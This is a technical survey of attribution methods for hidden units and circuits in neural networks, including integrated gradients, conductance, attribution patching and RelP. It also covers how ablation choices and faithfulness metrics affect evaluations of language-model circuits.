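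The computation that Marks and colleagues describe implies that all the units in a layer move together, although their formula and the one in Arora and colleagues are written for a single unit and seem to describe moving each unit alone. Marks and colleagues process units in parallel unless one is downstream of another. The amount of computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network but not with the number of units, which would be impossible if each unit moved alone. In the example, neither unit is downstream of the other, but moving them together halves the score each gets when moved alone, because the output is the product of the two units.

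The Captum library's layer version of IG also moves the whole layer at once. It records the layer's activations at the baseline and at the input, then applies ordinary IG between them, which gives ½ and ½. A separate conductance function, described in Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation, returns each neuron's total conductance, here ⅓ and ⅔. Moving units one at a time would add little, because a single forward pass with the unit set to its baseline gives exactly the same number.

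A user who reads a unit's layer-level IG score as the effect of ablating that unit would therefore be off by a factor of two, even in this tiny network.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the effect of one unit by running the model on one prompt and replacing the unit's activation with its value on another. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the output is the difference between the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". The second prompt serves as the baseline, which is often easier to justify than a black image, but each unit needs its own forward pass.

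Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these separate runs with a linear approximation:

(h(x) − h(x′)) × ∂F/∂h, with the slope at x

Many papers reverse the sign because they measure the change from the original prompt to the patched one. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is activation times gradient. In the example, it is 1 for each unit, which is the exact effect because F is linear in each unit when the other stays fixed. For an output of h² at h = 1, it would be 2, although setting h to 0 lowers the output by only 1.

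The scores also depend on which prompt is the original. If the model instead runs at x = 0 and receives activations from x = 1, both slopes are 0, so both scores are 0. These scores are also correct, because raising h₁ to 1 has no effect while h₂ is 0.

The same idea can score a connection between two units. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the sender u by the slope of the output with respect to the receiver's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average that slope over N points between the baseline and the input:

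(u(x) − u(x′)) × (1/N) Σₖ ∂F/∂(input of v), with the slope at point k

This is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Arora and colleagues point out that its version for single units is nearly the same as conductance. It averages the slopes and then multiplies by the unit's total change, whereas conductance multiplies each slope by the unit's change at that step. The results agree if the unit changes at a constant rate, as h₁ does in the example, where both methods give it ⅓. But h₂ rises slowly at first and quickly later, when the output's slope with respect to it is larger, so EAP-IG gives it ½ instead of ⅔. The total is then ⅚ instead of 1, so this version can violate completeness even with unlimited steps.

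### RelP: freezing the nonlinear parts

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the change in activation but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced it, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently. The forward pass stays as it was. In the backward pass, certain quantities count as constants, shown here in square brackets:

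| Operation | Ordinary computation | Backward pass in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU, an activation function | z × σ(z) | z × [σ(z)] |
| RMSNorm, which rescales a list | zᵢ / √(mean of z²) | zᵢ / [√(mean of z²)] |
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖvₖ | Σₖ [Aₖ]vₖ |

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Aₖ is a head's attention to token k, and vₖ is the information the head takes from that token.

Freezing can correct a misleading slope. At z = −3, SiLU outputs −0.14 and has a slope of −0.09, so gradient times input gives +0.26, which has the wrong sign. With σ(z) frozen at 0.047, the score is −3 × 0.047 = −0.14, which equals the output. RMSNorm has a different problem. Doubling all its inputs leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient times input scores add up to about zero whatever the output is. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse. With the divisor frozen, the scores add up to the output again.

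However, because RelP's backward pass treats the attention weights as fixed, it assigns a score of zero to any unit that affects the output only by changing which tokens a head attends to.

The half rule deals with multiplication. Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but gradient times input gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Scaling both numbers by a factor c scales the product by c², and for any function with this property, Euler's theorem says that gradient times input is twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient, which a program can do by replacing the product p with

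½p + ½[p]

This has the same value as p but half the slope. Without the half rule, the total would double every time a path went through a gated MLP. In the example, the rule turns scores of 1 and 1 into ½ and ½.

Arora and colleagues prove that RelP satisfies completeness, but their proof assumes a zero baseline. With another prompt as the baseline, the scores can add up to the wrong total. If h₁ and h₂ both go from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3, but RelP gives each unit a score of 1, for a total of 2. RelP also has several versions, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list different possible rules for linear layers. One of these rules emphasises positive contributions, and a strong enough emphasis would turn it into the z⁺ rule, which Sixt and colleagues showed erases information from later layers.

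### Do internal scores have to add up?

Dhamdhere and colleagues objected to internal influence using a network with one hidden unit, h = −x, and output F = h. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output is −1. They argued that h should therefore score −1, which is its conductance, since it is the only hidden unit. Internal influence gives +1 because raising h raises the output. They called this disagreement in sign "highly undesirable" and attributed it to internal influence having no factor for how the unit itself changes.

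Leino and colleagues replied that this objection assumes completeness, which they saw no reason to require. In their view, attribution measures how much of the output is due to a unit, while influence measures how sensitive the output is to that unit. They added that game theory has an accepted measure of voting power that doesn't satisfy completeness, and that the appropriate measure depends on how independent the voters are. They suspected that attribution and influence are both useful.

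Leino and colleagues are right that +1 is a correct sensitivity. They also prove that internal influence is the only measure that satisfies their axioms, but one of those axioms requires each variable's score in a linear model to equal its coefficient. That axiom already treats scores as sensitivities, much as completeness treats them as shares of a difference.

Their own experiments weaken the defence somewhat. They ranked units by influence but then tested the effect of removing the highest-ranked ones by setting them to zero. A unit that is already at zero can have a large influence, but removing it changes nothing.

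Completeness doesn't settle how to predict the effect of removing a unit either. The exact effect of ablating each of h₁ and h₂ is 1, so any method whose scores must add up to 1 gets at least one of them wrong. A researcher looking for units to ablate therefore has no reason to require completeness, though it is a sensible requirement for dividing up the output.

In a transformer, completeness need not hold for a layer's attention heads and MLP neurons, because the residual stream lets information bypass them. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that a layer's conductances add up to the full change in output when every path from input to output passes through that layer. For F = x + h with h = x², the output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the conductance of h is 1. The other 1 comes from the x term, which bypasses h.

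This bypass carries a lot of information in practice. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) extended internal influence from single units to whole paths by multiplying the slopes from each unit to the next. They searched for the most influential path from each word to BERT's output, and 75.4% of the nodes on these paths were skip connections, which carry the residual stream past the attention heads.

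### What remains of implementation invariance

Implementation invariance makes sense for inputs because networks that compute the same function have the same inputs, but a hidden unit in one network may have no counterpart in another. For example, a network could compute x³ with a single hidden unit, h = x³, and copy its value to the output. This network has no unit corresponding to h₁, so it has no score to compare with h₁'s.

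Shrikumar and colleagues nevertheless say that their version of conductance inherits implementation invariance, which is true in a narrower sense. Suppose two networks have a layer whose units compute the same functions of the input, and the output depends on that layer in the same way. The units then have equal conductances however the networks carry out these computations, whereas DeepLIFT can give them different scores.

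Leino and colleagues propose a requirement for individual units, called slice invariance. A unit's score must stay the same if the unit computes the same function of the input and the output responds to it in the same way for every input, even if the rest of the layer changes. Suppose the second unit in the example stores x instead of x², and the network squares it later:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x, F = h₁ × h₂²

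h₁ is unchanged, and for any given x the output is still h₁ × x². The conductance of h₁ is also still ⅓, but its score from the straight line through activation space falls from ½ to ⅓. This is a drawback of the straight line, because a neuron's score can depend on how its neighbour encodes the same information.

### Cost

The table gives each method's scores for the original example and the number of backward passes it needs to score every unit in a network. N is the number of steps.

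| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RelP | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Internal influence along the input path | ⅓ | ½ | N |
| EAP-IG for single units | ⅓ | ½ | N |
| Conductance | ⅓ | ⅔ | N |
| Straight line in activation space | ½ | ½ | N per layer |
| Exact ablation | 1 | 1 | none, but one forward pass per unit |

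Attribution patching and RelP also need two forward passes, one for each prompt. Methods that follow the input path can score all layers at once, because each backward pass gives the slopes for every unit. The straight-line method needs separate passes for each layer, because changing one layer also changes the layers above it. Arora and colleagues count 10 backward passes for this method and one for RelP, but according to Marks and colleagues, the 10 passes have to be repeated for each layer. A model with 32 layers and one set of units in each would therefore need 320 backward passes.

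Running time also depends on the implementation. Shrikumar and colleagues took 564 seconds to compute conductance with 10 steps on a network for handwritten digits, and 1,083 seconds with 100 steps. The time less than doubled partly because their code processed only one image's steps at a time. DeepLIFT, which doesn't need an integral, took 15 seconds.

Exact ablation is practical for a few hundred attention heads. It is much less practical for sparse autoencoders, where Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every number in the original activations, and each feature can have a different effect at each token. Researchers can still select candidates with a method that needs less compute and then ablate those exactly.

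## How should the faithfulness of a layer-level explanation be measured?

Layer-level attributions are easier to check than saliency maps because a researcher can set a hidden unit to any chosen value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The researcher can give the unit the exact value it has on another real prompt, whereas deleting part of a photograph to test a saliency map leaves a hole that no camera would produce. The check also needs no retraining, so it tests the network that people use.

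The off-distribution problem partly remains. If some units keep their values from one prompt and others receive values from another, each value is realistic but the combination may never occur. Researchers also have to decide what counts as removing a unit, and their choice can greatly change the result.

### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

For a single unit, a researcher can ablate it and compare the change in output with its score. Checking a whole set of units takes two measures. The set is called a circuit, and often it is just the k units with the highest scores. Let m measure the behaviour, for example as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". The researcher records m for the intact model (M), for the model with every unit ablated (∅), for the circuit with all other units ablated (C), and for the model with only the circuit ablated (M∖C):

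circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name. This measure is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

For example, suppose four units produce the output

F = max(h₁, h₂) + h₃ − h₄

with h₁ = h₂ = 3, h₃ = 2 and h₄ = 1. The intact output is 4, and setting all four units to zero gives 0.

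| Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Faithfulness | Output without the circuit | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₃ | 5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| h₁, h₃, h₄ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃ | 5 | 1.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| all four | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

h₄ lowers the output, so faithfulness rises above 1 when the circuit leaves it out. The circuit of h₁, h₃ and h₄ has perfect faithfulness, but 75% of the output remains when this circuit is removed, because h₂ can replace h₁.

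Real models show the same pattern. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) selected sets of attention heads in two Llama models. One set kept 69.9% of the larger model's accuracy when all other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing that set lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. According to the paper, high faithfulness can come from redundancy or from switching off heads that interfere with the task.

### What to put in the unit's place

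Researchers usually replace a unit's value with zero, its average or its value on another prompt. Suppose a unit h is 10 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones, and the output is h − 10.5, where a positive output favours the plural verb. The table shows the effect of each replacement on a plural prompt.

| Replacement | Value of h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −10.5 |
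| Mean | 10.5 | 0 |
| Value on the singular prompt | 10 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation removes the constant 10 along with the difference of 1 that carries the information about number. The output falls to a level that no prompt produces, so the unit looks far more important for agreement than it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a hidden unit, so it repeats its main zero-ablation experiments using mean ablation.

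Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a unit's activation, but the mean may be a value the unit never takes. For example, if a unit h is always −1 or 1, with a mean of 0, and the output is h², mean ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0. Swapping −1 and 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the unit doesn't help the model distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also lists unpredictable effects on performance among the objections to mean ablation. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because it produces much more complete circuits than activation patching. But in early experiments, the paper's circuits did much worse on a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other training texts instead of the mean.

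Counterfactual ablation replaces a unit's value with its value on a paired prompt, so the replacement is always a value the unit takes on a real input. But the method detects only what differs between the two prompts. For example, "The parent" and "The parents" both call for a verb, so the units that make the model expect a verb have much the same values on both prompts and can seem irrelevant.

The choice of ablation also changes the scale. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 5, and taking every activation from the opposite prompt reverses it to −5. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 favours neither verb, but its faithfulness is (0 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.5, so a score of 50% can mean that the circuit does nothing useful. If replacing every activation with its mean gives a logit difference of 0, the same circuit output has a faithfulness of 0.

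### How far the scores move

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit should make the model choose "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference between the names when they replaced whole units outside the circuit, at particular token positions, with their means.

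Ablating connections between units instead of whole units raised the score substantially. The version that also specified token positions matches the proposed circuit most closely, yet its median score was well over 100%. Taking replacement activations from another prompt instead of using the mean lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

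The recovery score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5. Averaging first gives a recovery of 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 90% and 500%, which average 295%. For the GPT-2 circuit, calculating the percentage first also gave higher scores, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average can hide poor results on many prompts.

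In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, the choice of ablation can even determine which circuit is correct. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every text, so replacing that connection's value with its value on another text (counterfactual ablation) changes nothing, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had evaluated three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used or approximated counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues evaluated them against the counterfactual-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

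Miller and colleagues conclude that a task has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. They recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for a circuit that only chooses which name. This recommendation is reasonable, but it doesn't justify all the variation they found. The order of averaging and the number of prompts used to compute a mean don't define a task, so a score that depends on them is imprecise.

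A change in score also doesn't always mean that the mechanism is different. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched ESM-3, a protein model, for circuits that detect repeated sequences, using several kinds of counterfactual. It found that the choice of counterfactual affected how compact the circuits were more than it affected their mechanism.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues used these measures to compare kinds of units in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four versions of a subject-verb agreement task, with prompts ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each version, they scored units on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, and took the highest-scoring units as the circuit. To test the circuit on 40 other pairs, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's mean and measured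 the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

When Arora and colleagues used IG scores, circuits of MLP activations (the values in the MLP's wide middle layer) were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed similarly, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Replacing IG with RelP closed that gap. A circuit of about 200 neurons then reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has more than 450,000 such neurons at each token.

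RelP did better than IG in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. One exception was autoencoder features of the residual stream. The advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models, and it held when the scores used a baseline of zero instead of a paired prompt. In that setting, the methods ranked the same under mean and zero ablation, so the main conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the type of ablation.

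The evaluation ablates only the kind of unit under study, so the attention heads presumably kept working and could still carry information from the subject to the verb. The result therefore doesn't show that 200 neurons alone determine the verb, and it covers only sentences that follow fixed templates. Ten steps may also be too few for IG, which often needs hundreds when it scores input tokens, so the comparison shows only that RelP beats a ten-step approximation of IG.

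Changing the neurons' activations is a more direct check of what they do. For 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of selected neurons by chosen factors. In most cases, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. On the Dallas question, they sorted 23 neurons into six groups by their apparent roles. Five of the groups changed the top answer in the expected way, but the group for the concept "state" didn't change it, despite its plausible label and high attribution.

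### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparing methods on circuits of a single size can favour whichever method suits that size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. With k as the share of connections kept, they calculate

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

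The circuit performance ratio (CPR) favors circuits that raise performance, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from matching the full model, so 0 is best. The benchmark covers four models and tasks such as arithmetic, science questions and choosing between names. It uses counterfactual ablation for all evaluations.

The table gives some of the CMD scores, with five steps for the IG versions.

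| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| IG along the input path | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
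| IG in activation space | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained the whole model would score about 0.75, so random circuits are only slightly better than that. Mueller and colleagues found that IG along the input path did best on average, but its lead on CMD is narrow. It averages 0.068 over the 11 combinations of model and task, against 0.075 for plain attribution patching, and the whole difference comes from Qwen on the names task.

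IG's advantage is clearer on CPR, where it beat plain attribution patching in all 11 combinations (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). But its CPR score reached 3.20 for Gemma on the names task, which means its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding units that help with a task, but they don't reproduce what the model does.

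CMD also depends little on very small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the connections would score only about 0.01 worse. This may be why RelP, which did well with a few hundred neurons, has no clear lead on CMD. On Llama-3.1, its average CMD of 0.08 only ties with plain attribution patching, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark. They also reported the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a small advantage.

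Exact patching, which measures the true effect of each connection, did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, and exact patching ranked that circuit's connections worse than random scores did. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of its poor performance. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

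Arad and colleagues report another weakness of IG's connection scores, whose sign can change from one sample of prompts to another. One team recalculated the scores on repeated random samples of the training data and discarded connections with unstable signs. Their full method did well on most tasks, with a CMD of 0.01 for Qwen on the names task, but it scored 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, where IG along the input path scored 0.14. The multiple-choice task has only 50 private test questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result seems to conflict with the organisers' summary that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines.

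### Size and direction

Circuit tests evaluate units in sets, so they can hide errors in the individual scores. The October 2026 study by Xie and Al-Moubayed tested scores one unit at a time by steering GPT-2 with single sparse-autoencoder features. For their small network, IG and SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of the steering effects (about 0.28) and did not predict their direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a linear classifier on the features. IG and SHAP give identical scores for a linear classifier, and the results were similar, with a correlation of 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction.

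The way the scores were averaged probably contributed to the failure on direction, as did the mismatch between the classifiers and GPT-2. A feature's IG score in the linear classifier is its weight times the difference between its activation and a baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed used the average activation over 100 sentences as the baseline, then averaged the scores over 2,000 other sentences. If a feature has a weight of 2 and its activation averages 0.50 in the baseline sample and 0.48 in the other, its average score is 2 × (0.48 − 0.50) = −0.04. Sampling error has made the score negative, even though raising the feature's activation would raise the classifier's output.

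The classifier's weights, which avoid this problem, had a 0.41 correlation with the direction of the effects. Scores for single sentences also did better than averages. Among features active in the sentence, SHAP's single-sentence scores had weak positive correlations with the signed effects of ablation (means of 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the small network), while its averages had negative ones (−0.31 and −0.44).

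Single-sentence scores also correlated better with the size of effects across all features (0.41 against −0.27 in the linear classifier). Most of that advantage came from inactive features, because ablating a feature that is already zero changes nothing. Among active features, single-sentence scores had no advantage (0.20 against 0.29).

The result also depends on which tokens are steered. The scores described only the last token, and when Xie and Al-Moubayed steered the feature at every token, IG's correlation with the size of the measured effects in the small network fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Agreement between methods did not indicate accuracy. In the small network, IG's rankings correlated at 0.62 with SHAP's and 0.80 with those of gradient times input, much higher than any method's correlation with the measured effects.

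### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can also score entire layers. In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) built image classifiers whose output stage combines the activations of every layer, using weights the network calculates for each image. Vessio used these weights as layer scores and compared them with IG and activation times gradient. To test the scores, Vessio masked one layer's contribution at a time, recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability, and computed the rank correlation between the drops and the scores.

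| Data | Layers | IG | Activation × gradient | LAYA weights | Same ranking for every image | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Paintings | 12 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | −0.01 |

IG's high values on the small networks are weaker evidence than they seem. With three layers, a random ranking is exactly right one time in six. On CIFAR-10, using the same ranking for every image did as well as IG, because the last layer nearly always mattered most. The paintings are a harder test, and the best method there depends on the measure. IG had the highest correlation across all 12 layers, but removing the layer it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by only 0.47, compared with 0.57 for activation times gradient and 0.58 for LAYA's weights. The masking also seems to affect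 only what the output stage receives, so it doesn't measure a layer's influence through the layers above it.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and IG at the input, so comparing the two methods also compares the part of the network after that layer with the whole network. Rao and colleagues removed this difference by treating the lower layers as fixed preprocessing and applying every method to the same activations.

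On grids of four photographs, IG did poorly at locating the correct photograph when applied at the input. At the last convolutional layer, IG and gradient times input located it about as well as Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM also did poorly when applied at early layers. This pattern held across seven convolutional networks, so Grad-CAM's apparent superiority was mostly due to the layer where people apply it.

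The last layer isn't the right choice for everyone, because an attribution there explains only the final part of the computation. Its coarse map, stretched over the photograph, shows roughly where a unit is but not which pixels activated it.

### A protocol for layer-level scores

These results suggest a procedure that would catch most of the errors described so far.

1. State the question. A unit that produced most of an output may be easy to replace, and a unit that is currently zero may still change the output when someone increases it. These cases need different scores.
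2. Fix the layer, the kind of unit, the token positions and the ablation before comparing methods. Then keep the selected units and repeat the evaluation with another ablation, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does for sets of attention heads.
3. Include random controls of the same size, drawn from the same layers and limited to active units. If the researcher searched through many candidate sets, the control should repeat the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this by rerunning its whole selection procedure under a null hypothesis in which the labels within each pair are interchangeable.
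4. Check single-unit scores against exact ablation for a sample that includes low-scoring units as well as the top ones. For scores that share credit between units, such as IG in activation space, some disagreement is expected.
5. Test sign and size separately, and use enough units. With 20 units, unrelated rankings often have correlations of 0.2 or more by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew ten random samples of 20, and none of the resulting correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.
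6. Choose the units on one set of prompts and test them on another. New wording is a stronger test than new examples from the same template, and Mueller and colleagues' private test set for the names task at least uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.
7. Randomize the layers above the units and compute the scores again. The activations at the chosen layer stay the same, so if the scores barely change, they mostly reflect how active the units are. A large change shows only that the scores depend on the upper layers, not that they are correct.

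### What redundancy and compensation hide

Even exact ablation can give a misleading answer when units stand in for one another. In the earlier example with max(h₁, h₂), removing either unit alone changes nothing. Networks can also compensate actively, with a second unit that switches on only when the first one fails:

b = ReLU(1 − 2a), F = a + b

With a = 1, b is 0 and the output is 1. Setting a to 0 raises b to 1, so the output stays at 1. Ablating b alone also changes nothing. Activation times gradient assigns 1 to a and 0 to b, which correctly identifies a as the source of the output. Exact ablation assigns 0 to both, which is also correct, since removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. If the researcher removes a while holding b at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows a's contribution.

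Language models have such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the names task. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across four replacement values, where 0.5 is chance. Its own method, which selects heads that become important once others are removed, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with the same values. Changing the replacement value therefore did not make up for ablating heads one at a time.

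Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, but the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 100 billion pairs at a single token. Researchers have to start from a set of units they suspect, so they will probably miss a backup for a mechanism that nobody has found.

Both circuit measures can miss units whose effects cancel. Suppose F = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where the units have values 4, 2 and 2, and ablation sets a unit to zero. A circuit containing only h₁ reproduces the full output of 4, and removing h₁ lowers the output to 0. The circuit therefore has perfect faithfulness and completeness, although removing h₂ or h₃ alone would change the output by 2. On prompts where h₂ and h₃ do not cancel, this circuit would give the wrong output.
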